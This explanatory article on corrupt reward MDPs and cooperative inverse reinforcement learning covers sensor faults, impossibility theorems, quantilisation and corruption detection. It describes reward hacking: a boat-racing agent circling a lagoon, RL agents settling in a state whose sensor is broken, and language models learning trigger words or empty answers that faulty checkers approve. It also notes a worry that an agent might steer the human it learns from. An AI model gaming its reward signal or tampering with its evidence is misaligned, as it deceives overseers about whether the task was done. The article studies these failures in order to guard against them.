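# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the true reward when the agent's senses are corrupted

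## What are sensory corruption and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person without initially knowing what the person wants. The robot learns this by watching the person act. Sensory corruption is a systematic misreading of evidence about what the person wants, and it depends on the robot's situation when it receives the evidence. The original CIRL model does not include such misreadings because it assumes that the robot always sees the person's actions correctly, though real cameras and microphones may not capture them correctly.

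*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of this fault, a household robot with a sensor that scores its work. Standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor, which then returns the highest possible score even though the household gains nothing. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries things out and repeats whatever scores well, so it will go back to the shower and stay there.

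A second robot receives no score and instead works out what its owner wants by watching her behaviour. This goes well in most of the house, but in the sunroom glare distorts the camera image, and whenever the owner waves the robot away, the picture shows her beckoning. The robot concludes that she wants it in the sunroom. Everitt and colleagues describe the general case, in which a CIRL agent misinterprets the supervisor's action in one state and rates that state far too highly. In the conference version of the paper, they attribute the same mistake to a robot that only watches and plays no cooperative game, so cooperation does not cause it.

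### Markov decision processes and corrupt reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set S of states, such as "robot in the kitchen, dishes dirty", and a set A of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Everitt and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and 1 and let them depend only on the state. Enlarging the set of states allows the same setup to represent rewards that also depend on the action.

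An ordinary MDP has one reward function, and the agent (the robot or program that makes the choices) receives its values as they are. A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) has two. The true reward, written Ṙ with a dot, is how good a state is by the human's own standard. The observed reward, written R̂ with a hat, is the number that reaches the agent through its sensors. A corruption function C connects them. The whole model is the tuple

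μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

where R is the set of values that a reward can take. The corruption function takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In the shower, the robot's sensor returns 1 whatever the true reward r is, so C(shower, r) = 1. In the kitchen the sensor works, so C(kitchen, r) = r. Suppose the true reward is 0 in the shower and 0.9 in a kitchen that the robot is keeping clean. The robot then observes 1 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen, so the shower wrongly appears better. The shower is a corrupt state, which is a state where the evidence about reward is wrong.

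The robot knows that it is in the shower, but not that the shower breaks its sensor. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent receives a correct signal about which state it is in and that the corruption function C stays the same over time. They list relaxing both assumptions among their open questions. They also exclude cases in which the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, since one could then define a correct reward function. The agent they study knows only that its environment belongs to some class M of candidates. A reward reading of 1 in the shower is consistent with a candidate in which showers are valuable and the sensor works, and also with one in which showers are worthless and the sensor is broken. Without any limit on what C may be, no agent can resolve this ambiguity.

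To compare agents, Everitt and colleagues use regret, the true reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Let Ġ(μ, π, s₀, t) be the true reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ up to time t, starting from state s₀. Then

Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [ Ġ(μ, π′, s₀, t) − Ġ(μ, π, s₀, t) ]

Ignoring the walk between rooms, a robot that spends 100 steps in the shower collects a true reward of 0, while an informed robot would have collected 90 in the kitchen, so its regret is 90. Its observed reward over the same period is 100, more than it could have earned in the kitchen, so regret has to be measured in true reward. The agent never sees the true reward, and its policy can depend only on past states, past actions and observed rewards. The worst-case regret for a class M is the policy's largest regret in any environment of the class. Researchers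 often divide regret by t. If this average falls to zero as t grows, the agent eventually does as well per step as one that knew everything. If it stays near 1, the agent has settled on close to the worst available choice.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The robot in the sunroom has no reward reading to corrupt, so its case involves a different kind of inference, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for good behaviour, whereas IRL starts with behaviour assumed to be good and looks for the rewards that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to describe every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal.

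The condition they arrived at is short. Suppose that the person takes action a₁ in state s. The reward of s itself is the same whichever action she takes, so it cannot explain her choice. The explanation must lie in where the actions lead. If V(s′) stands for the reward she can expect from s′ onwards, with later rewards counting for less, her choice is optimal only if

Σ T(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a

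with both sums running over the possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture on the paper, derives the inequality in a few lines from the standard equation for an optimal policy.

Inequalities of this sort rule out some reward functions but seldom leave only one. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They used a rule of thumb to pick, from the remaining reward functions, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Instead of choosing one, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave each reward function a prior probability and updated the distribution using the expert's actions. CIRL adopts this approach.

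### The cooperative game

In IRL the robot only watches, and the person acts as an expert would if no robot were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this approach to build a helpful robot. First, if the robot adopts the reward function it infers, it may watch someone make coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, harder problem is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they don't stop to point out where the spare beans are or explain what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

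Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a player. A CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of the next state given the current state and both players' actions. Θ is a set of possible reward parameters, each representing one thing the human might want. The shared reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) gives the payoff for a given θ. (In the CRMDP, R denoted the set of reward values.) P₀ is the distribution over the initial state and θ, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

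The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution P₀ that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same payoff. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on reward readings, and the robot learns about θ only from the human's actions.

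The learning follows Bayes' rule. The robot holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each candidate θ. After a human action aᴴ in state s, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ)

For each thing the person might want, the agent multiplies the old probability that she wants it by how likely she would have been to act as she did if she wanted it. The agent then rescales the results so that they total 1.

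Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then acts alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between, and that the robot begins with all values of θ equally likely. The robot sees her make two staples, which has likelihood 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for the rest. Its new belief is therefore uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best final move is the one that is worth the most when θ equals this mean. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips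 are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

The human in this example follows a fixed rule, but she shares the payoff and can do better by considering what the robot will infer. Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Making two staples would give her 1.02 now, against 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 now therefore gains her about 4. The two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, at θ = 41/92, and by symmetry the other threshold is 51/92. Between those values the human in the optimal solution makes one of each, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. This teaching behavior follows from the shared payoff and isn't programmed into the game.

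People are not perfectly rational, so *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models the human as noisily rational. She picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best result the pair can expect after that action. β sets how closely her choices track Q, from random near β = 0 to almost perfectly rational when β is large. Each action therefore shifts the robot's belief about what she wants but rarely rules out a possibility. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes and β = 5, a robot and a human who each took the other's reasoning into account cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot used standard IRL and the human ignored what it might infer. At β = 1, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The advantage of cooperation therefore depends on the human's actions carrying a good deal of information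 about her wishes. The test also simulated the humans from the same model that the robot used to interpret them.

Later writers mostly call the framework an "assistance game", as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does when it traces the idea back to CIRL.

### Where a faulty sensor enters

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in their definition that the players "observe each other's action selection". Subsequent work has mostly kept to this. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve CIRL games, and the robot's observations in their version are simply the human's actions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preference change from round to round and let the assistant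 see the payoff after each one, yet the assistant still sees the human's action exactly as she took it. (Their "assistance regret" compares the pair with a fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned, so it is a different quantity from the regret defined above.)

Everitt and colleagues added the assumption of sensory corruption to CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had defined without it. They distinguish the true human action ȧᴴ from the observed action âᴴ and assume that the two may systematically differ in certain states. The addition is modest, since any physical robot has to see a gesture before it can interpret it.

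In the office-supplies example, if a human with θ = 1/6 makes two staples but a fault in the robot's camera shows two paperclips, the robot correctly applies Bayes' rule to an action that never took place. Its belief then spreads over the range from 2/3 to 1, with a mean of 5/6, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 15 to the human, who could have had 75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal robot needs to carry forward only the current state and its belief about θ, so nothing later in the calculation will catch the error.

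A more careful robot could allow for the fault. It would ask how likely the image was, not the action:

P(âᴴ | s, θ) = Σ P(âᴴ | aᴴ, s) · P(aᴴ | s, θ)

where the sum runs over the actions that the human might really have taken. If the robot knew that its camera always swapped staples and paperclips in this room, it could swap them back. Usually it will not know, and must then form a belief about the camera as well as about the human, with the same images as evidence for both.

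In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) note that earlier analyses assumed both players see the full state of the world. They add to the game a function O that gives the probability of each player's observations. A fault such as a broken camera would be one form of O, though they use the function to study when a well-meaning assistant would obstruct the human's view. They solve each game with O given, whereas the agent in a CRMDP has to act without knowing C.

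### Noise, badly written rewards and irrational people

Several other faults can also give a robot the wrong idea of what people want. The mildest is random noise. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) treats the ordinary noisy reward as unbiased, meaning that single readings vary but their mean is the true reward. Averaging many readings therefore reduces the error. If the true value is 0.2 and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 independent readings will typically be within about 0.03 of the true value. Averaging doesn't help with the shower sensor, because it returns 1 every time and the average is as wrong as a single reading.

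The same paper also considers a harsher fault, in which a biased coin decides at each step whether the reading comes from the true source or may be corrupt. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this to the agent's reading of the next state. Current work on reinforcement learning commonly uses "corruption" in this sense, which describes an easier situation than the shower. The coin's outcome doesn't depend on where the agent is, and the 2025 paper keeps the probability of a corrupt reading below one half. An agent that returns to a state often enough will therefore collect mostly sound readings there in the long run, whereas one that returns to the shower will collect only corrupt ones.

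A badly written reward function is harder to distinguish from sensory corruption, and Everitt and colleagues deliberately treat the two together. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on the game's score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Its sensors worked, but the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. A CRMDP can represent this with a corruption function that inflates the reward in the lagoon. If the agent learns about each state only by visiting it, the mathematics is the same whether the error comes from the sensors or the reward function. The source matters once the agent can learn about one state while in another. A short circuit in the shower corrupts what the robot receives while it is there, but not what it may learn about the shower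 while in the kitchen. A scoring rule that gives the lagoon too high a reward, however, misleads the agent about the lagoon wherever the agent is.

An irrational human can mislead the robot even when its sensors work. If the owner beckons the robot into the sunroom out of habit, though she would be happier without it there, the camera accurately records a misleading act. Everitt and colleagues count this as reward corruption too, but they expect it to need different assumptions from a sensor fault. A camera plausibly works properly in most rooms, and designers can check it in some of them, but the owner has the same habits in every room.

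## Can an agent recover the true reward from its reward signal alone?

The household robot from the previous section observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen, and has no other evidence about either room. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the robot can assume nothing about how its sensor fails, it cannot learn which room is better by any method. They call the result a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation theory.

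### Two environments with the same readings

Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the class M of possible environments includes every true reward function and every corruption function. The theorem states that for any policy π, any starting state s₀ and any time t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

The worst-case regret of even the best policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

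The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻. The mirror image has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward and corruption function are

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

M contains μ⁻ because it contains every such pair of functions. Since the allowed rewards are evenly spaced, 1 − r is allowed whenever r is. In the robot's house, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen. In the mirror house, it is 1 in the shower and 0.1 in the kitchen, so the shower reading is correct and the kitchen reading is wrong.

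The robot observes the same rewards in both houses, since the two changes cancel:

C⁻(s, Ṙ⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C(s, Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

Since no policy has access to the true reward, every policy behaves identically in μ and μ⁻, however long it runs.

At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If G is the true reward that π expects to collect in μ over t steps, it expects t − G in μ⁻. Let H be the most that any policy can collect in μ and L the least. The best policy for μ⁻ is then the worst policy for μ, and it collects t − L in μ⁻. The regrets of π are

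- in μ: H − G
- in μ⁻: (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L

These two regrets add up to H − L, so at least one of them is at least half of H − L. If we choose the μ in M for which H − L is largest, this gap is the greatest regret that any policy can suffer anywhere in the class, and π suffers at least half of it in either μ or μ⁻.

Over 100 steps in the house, H is 90 and L is 0. A robot that always stays in the shower loses 90 in the original house and nothing in the mirror house, and one that always stays in the kitchen does the reverse. A robot that spends 50 steps in each room loses 45 in either house, and any other split loses more than 45 in one of them.

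With more rooms, the regret can be worse than the factor of one half suggests. If n rooms have identical readings, but one is truly worth 1 and the others 0, at least one room gets no more than 1/n of the robot's time. If that is the good room, the average regret is at least 1 − 1/n. If we ignore the time spent walking between rooms, a robot that divides its time evenly does no worse than this in any house. This agrees with Everitt and colleagues' summary that, without an assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

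Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the argument into a game for language models. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. The reports are accurate for four rounds, then flip. Either the payouts have swapped and the scorekeeper is honest, or the payouts are unchanged and the scorekeeper now reports the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports, however long the game continues. Nik Khah asked several older open models which explanation was correct, allowing them one letter and no written reasoning. After the flip, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, always answered that the scorekeeper was lying. Nothing in the history favours that answer, so it can only reflect the model's prior leaning.

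### Assumptions that limit the corruption

To get any further, the agent needs some guarantee about its sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose one with two parts, which they call limited reward corruption:

- The designers have made sure that every state in a set of safe states gives correct readings. A safe state might be the laboratory where they built and tested the robot.
- Among the remaining states, the risky ones, at most q are corrupt.

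The agent knows which states are safe and knows q, the limit on the number of corrupt states, but not which of the risky states are corrupt. This limit usually rules out the mirror image, in which all the true rewards are reversed but the readings stay the same. Reversing the rewards would make every uncorrupted state corrupt unless its reward is exactly one half, and in a house with many rooms that would produce more than q corrupt states.

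"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" also considers the assumption that the observed reward always stays within some small amount of the true reward. This assumption fails in all of the paper's examples, though it sounds natural. In the shower example, the observed reward differs from the true reward by the full range of the scale.

A safe state is of limited use if the robot learns about each room only by standing in it, because a correct reading in the laboratory reveals only the laboratory's reward. One check is more useful in Nik Khah's game. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so a single verified record of a round's true payout settles whether the scorekeeper is lying. Given such a record, Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58%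 of the time when the payouts had swapped. The 58% figure is less reliable because the model also made some mistakes on those histories when it was given the answer. An agent can evidently have conclusive evidence and still reach the wrong answer. The theorems don't cover this problem because their agents reason perfectly.

An agent might also do badly for reasons unrelated to corruption. The only good state might be hidden behind a false reading of 0 in an environment where everything else also reads 0, and no method could be expected to find it. To exclude such cases, Everitt and colleagues define an easy environment by three conditions:

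- The agent can reach any state from any other, so it never gets trapped.
- In each state, some action lets it stay there.
- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, are worth 0.5 or more.

Everitt and colleagues say the second condition seldom holds outside toy problems. They include it because an agent that fails even with this help is unlikely to do better without it.

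### High regret in an easy environment

The second negative result, Theorem 16, concerns two agents that start with a prior over the environments in the class and update it by Bayes' rule. The RL agent chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward, while the CR agent chooses the one with the highest expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues regard CIRL as one way to build a CR agent.

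The theorem states that whenever q is at least 2, and there are at least q risky states, there is a class of easy environments with limited corruption in which both agents suffer an average regret per step that approaches

1 − 1/(number of risky states)

The shorter conference paper has the number of all states in this formula, which is the same thing when no state is safe.

An environment might have ten risky rooms, numbered 1 to 10, with reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Every true reward is also one of these ten values, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The RL agent explores, finds that room 10 reads 1.0 and stays there. This is the right choice if all the sensors work, but the readings would be the same if room 10 were truly worth 0.1 and room 1 were truly worth 1.0. Only those two rooms would be corrupt, and the environment would be as easy as before because two true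 rewards have simply been swapped. The RL agent would then collect 0.1 per step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would collect 1.0 in room 1, so the RL agent's regret would grow by 0.9 per step forever.

The construction needs two faults in this house, one to inflate the reading of a bad room and another to lower the reading of the best one. If room 10 were really worth 0.1 and every other reading were correct, two of the ten rooms would be worth 0.1, but the easy-environment condition allows only one room below 0.15.

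The CR agent has the right objective and knows that sensors can fail. Suppose its prior leads it to distrust perfect scores, so after exploring it expects the most true reward from room 9, which reads 0.9. Another environment in the class gives the same ten readings, but there the true reward is 0.1 in room 9 and 1.0 in room 1. The CR agent cannot tell that it is in this environment, so it stays in room 9 and again loses 0.9 per step. Extreme suspicion doesn't help either, because an agent that preferred the room with the lowest reading would lose 0.9 per step in the environment where every sensor works.

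Further experience makes no difference, as Bayes' rule shows. Let μ and μ′ be two environments with the same transitions and the same readings. Every history h is equally likely in both, so

b(μ | h) / b(μ′ | h) = b(μ) / b(μ′)

If the agent starts out thinking μ is 99 times as likely as μ′, it will still think so after a million steps. Its desire for true reward determines how it acts on its beliefs, but its reward readings can't help it distinguish μ from μ′. The proof assumes that, in some environment, the prior leads the agent to consider one state strictly better than all the others after exploring. Almost all priors meet this condition, though some very uniform ones don't.

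Theorem 16 is a worst-case result. If environments like μ′ are rare and the CR agent's prior reflects this, its average regret over many environments may be small. Everitt and colleagues observe that in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if faults occurred at random. This is a strong point against the RL agent, which seeks out inflated readings, but a weaker one against a CR agent whose prior already discounts suspiciously high readings. However, someone has to supply that prior, and the agent cannot use the reward signal to check whether it is right.

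### Choosing at random among high readings

Both agents fail because they settle on a single state, and a fault there loses them all the true reward. Randomising the choice reduces this risk. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a method, called quantilisation, for objectives that leave out something the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't penalise causing a crash. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Taylor's proposal with other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective.

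In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, goes there and stays. A higher δ means higher observed rewards but leaves fewer states to choose from, so each corrupt state among them is more likely to be picked.

Let |S| be the number of states. In an easy environment at least (1 − δ)|S| states qualify, and at most q of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing and the sound ones are worth exactly δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

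δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

This is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and because no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The best threshold is about 0.968, and at least 32 states pass it. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt state and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.968, so its expected regret is no more than about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. In the house with ten rooms and two faults, it is 0.69, which is still better than 0.9.

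Everitt and colleagues compare the agent's random choice to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is fast on most lists and slow on a few. Shuffling protects against someone who deliberately supplies a list that Quicksort sorts slowly. Random choice likewise helps only if the faults tend to lie where the agent would otherwise go, rather than being scattered at random.

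The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Many ordinary learning algorithms add randomness to their actions, and Everitt and colleagues construct a case where this doesn't help. One of many actions leads to an uncorrupted state with a true reward slightly below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent chooses between the two states with equal probability, which halves the loss.

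If an agent can't earn reward by standing still, quantilisation has to choose among policies that get their reward from different states. Otherwise the agent might only be choosing between different routes to the same shower. Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for a general version of this method, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use because the agent has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. The bound is also often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between good states earns little in any one of them. They are more hopeful about the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so they guess that a quantilising agent could give up about a fifth of the score and then choose from many winning policies.

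Quantilisation does not recover the true reward. An agent that has picked the shower cannot find out that its reward is corrupted, so it will stay there. Quantilisation's guarantee covers only the average over the agent's random choice.

### The 2017 gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

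Two of the agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The first took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The second, the softmax agent, was more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. The other agents were quantilisers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table gives the average reward per step, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilisers' true reward.

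| Agent | 1 goal: observed | 1 goal: true | 2 goals: observed | 2 goals: true | 4 goals: observed | 4 goals: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.934 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.918 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.931 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.926 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
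| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.944 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.915 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Judged by observed reward alone, it did about as well as the quantilisers with four goals, but they earned over 70 times as much true reward.

The quantilisers' standard deviations are large because they choose at random among high-reward tiles. With four goals and one corrupt tile, choosing among the five with equal probability gives a true reward of 0.9 four times in five and 0 otherwise, so a typical run either clearly succeeds or completely fails. The mean is then 0.72 and the standard deviation 0.36, close to the figures in the table.

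With a single goal tile, the same arithmetic predicts 0.45, but the quantilisers did worse. At δ = 0.8 they averaged 0.049, which implies that about 19 runs in 20 ended on the corrupt tile. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Their bound for one corrupt tile in 25 would limit regret to 0.36, but it doesn't apply here, because at least 20 of the tiles are worth only 0.1 and the environment is not easy in their sense. The conference paper reports only the four-goal results, which are the most favourable to quantilisation.

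The experiment shows how a false reward reading affects Q-learning and how much random choice helps. It doesn't test the paper's claims about CIRL, because none of its agents used CIRL or otherwise learned from human behaviour.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three larger tasks. The quantilisers ranked human demonstrations by the flawed reward and imitated only the top fraction, so they needed human data as well as a reward signal. In one task, a car had to drive out of a valley but was rewarded for how far to the right it was. An agent that maximised this reward parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finishing line. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was clearly better than imitating all of them in a task with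 a hopping robot, but quantilisation was somewhat worse than full imitation in the other two tasks.

Carey also found that quantilisation has the best guarantee when the demonstrations are good enough and the flawed reward can overstate performance without limit but understate it only by a bounded amount. If the understatement has no limit, quantilisation has no guarantee. A shower that reads 1 is an example of overstatement, while a sensor that reports a good room as worthless understates performance.

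### Detecting corruption by its shape

If the robot knows something about how true rewards vary from place to place, it may be able to find the corrupt states themselves. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward changes gradually and that corruption shows up as a spike. The agent has a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards satisfy

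|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

so states that are close together have similar true rewards. Two readings clash if they differ by more than this distance allows. Mancuso and colleagues measure how badly each state clashes with others, either by counting the clashes or by adding up their sizes. They assume that every corrupt state clashes more with the sound states alone than any sound state clashes with all the states together. They also assume that at least one state is sound.

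Their algorithm sorts the states from most to least clashing and works down the list. It marks each state as corrupt if that state clashes with any state not yet marked, and stops at the first one that doesn't. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm marks every corrupt state and no others.

One test grid, for example, has 25 tiles, with a goal worth 10 in one corner and lower rewards further away, down to 6. Two other corners are worth 6 but read 11. The distance between tiles is the number of steps between them. A false corner reads 11 while its neighbours, one step away, read 7 and 6, so it clashes with both. It clashes with eight sound tiles in total, while a sound tile clashes with at most two tiles, the false corners. The algorithm therefore marks the two corners first, then stops.

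This avoids the No Free Lunch theorem. Reversing all the true rewards would leave them just as smooth, but the false readings would then be the ones that fit together in the reversed grid, which the spikiness assumption rules out.

Identifying a corrupt state doesn't reveal its true reward, but the rewards of the sound states limit what it can be. The true reward of state x must be at least the largest value of Ṙ(y) − d(x, y) over all sound states y. For each false corner this lower limit is 6, which happens to equal the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues have the agent use the lower limit as its reward and prove that it then finds an optimal policy if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state.

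A standard learning algorithm that treated the readings as true rewards went to a corner with a false reading and earned an average true reward of 48. With the detection method, it earned 64, the best possible, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes as the same algorithm given the true rewards. In a second grid, corrupt tiles lay across the best route, so the proof no longer applied. The agent still earned 64, but needed 2.1 times the data.

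The weak point is that someone has to provide the distance function, which amounts to a good deal of knowledge about the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues name learning it from data as a priority for future work. The version that works during learning also needs the spikiness assumption to hold along every path the agent might take, and some sensor faults aren't spiky. If glare fades gradually from the sunroom into the hall, the false readings may fit together as well as true ones, in which case the algorithm won't detect them.

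*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes a different assumption and trains policies against all possible reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. Here too, someone has to know how closely the signal tracks the true reward, and the agent can't learn that from the signal itself.

### Language models and faulty checkers

Much of the recent work on false reward signals concerns language models that learn from automatic checkers. The model writes several answers to a problem. A program or a second model marks each answer as right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. In CRMDP terms, each answer can count as a state, and a wrong answer that the checker approves is a corrupt state.

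Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to a perfect checker for decimal sums. When they flipped its marks at random, at moderate rates, the model learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and again reached about the same accuracy. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker approved anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the sound checker. When the approved word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of reasonable arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

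The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the checker at first approved very few wrong answers. The initial rate depends on how often an untrained model triggers the fault, and training changes how often this happens. Similarly, a new robot spends little time in the shower before it discovers what the sensor does there. But a fault has to be reliable to have this effect. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

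Random errors are less harmful because the model can't learn to produce them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a rule that reverses the marks of a whole group of answers with probability p. If tests supply all the marks and p is below one half, the average update still points in the right direction. The paper adds that this result is specific to the rule and isn't true of faulty checkers in general.

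Similar failures have occurred without anyone introducing the fault deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematical answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

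## Does an agent that learns from behaviour gain by corrupting its evidence?

As Theorem 16 shows, an agent that aims at true reward can still settle in a bad state. A CIRL agent also aims at true reward, but it learns from a person's actions instead of reward readings. Everitt and colleagues (2017) had heard AI safety researchers disagree, in informal discussions at conferences, about whether this protects the agent from corruption, but they did not name the researchers. Some argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its senses because it uses them only as evidence of what the human wants. Others replied that the agent is as exposed to corruption as an RL agent because it never observes the reward itself, only the human's actions, which depend on the reward.

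Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original CIRL paper, later defended the more optimistic view in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a reward signal is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself. An agent built on this principle has no reason to take over the signal, just as a dieter gains nothing by rigging the bathroom scales. Stuart Armstrong had already objected to CIRL in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), though he worried that the agent would steer the human rather than misread her.

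Russell's argument is about what an agent would choose to do to its senses, not about senses that fail on their own, as the robot's camera does in the sunroom.
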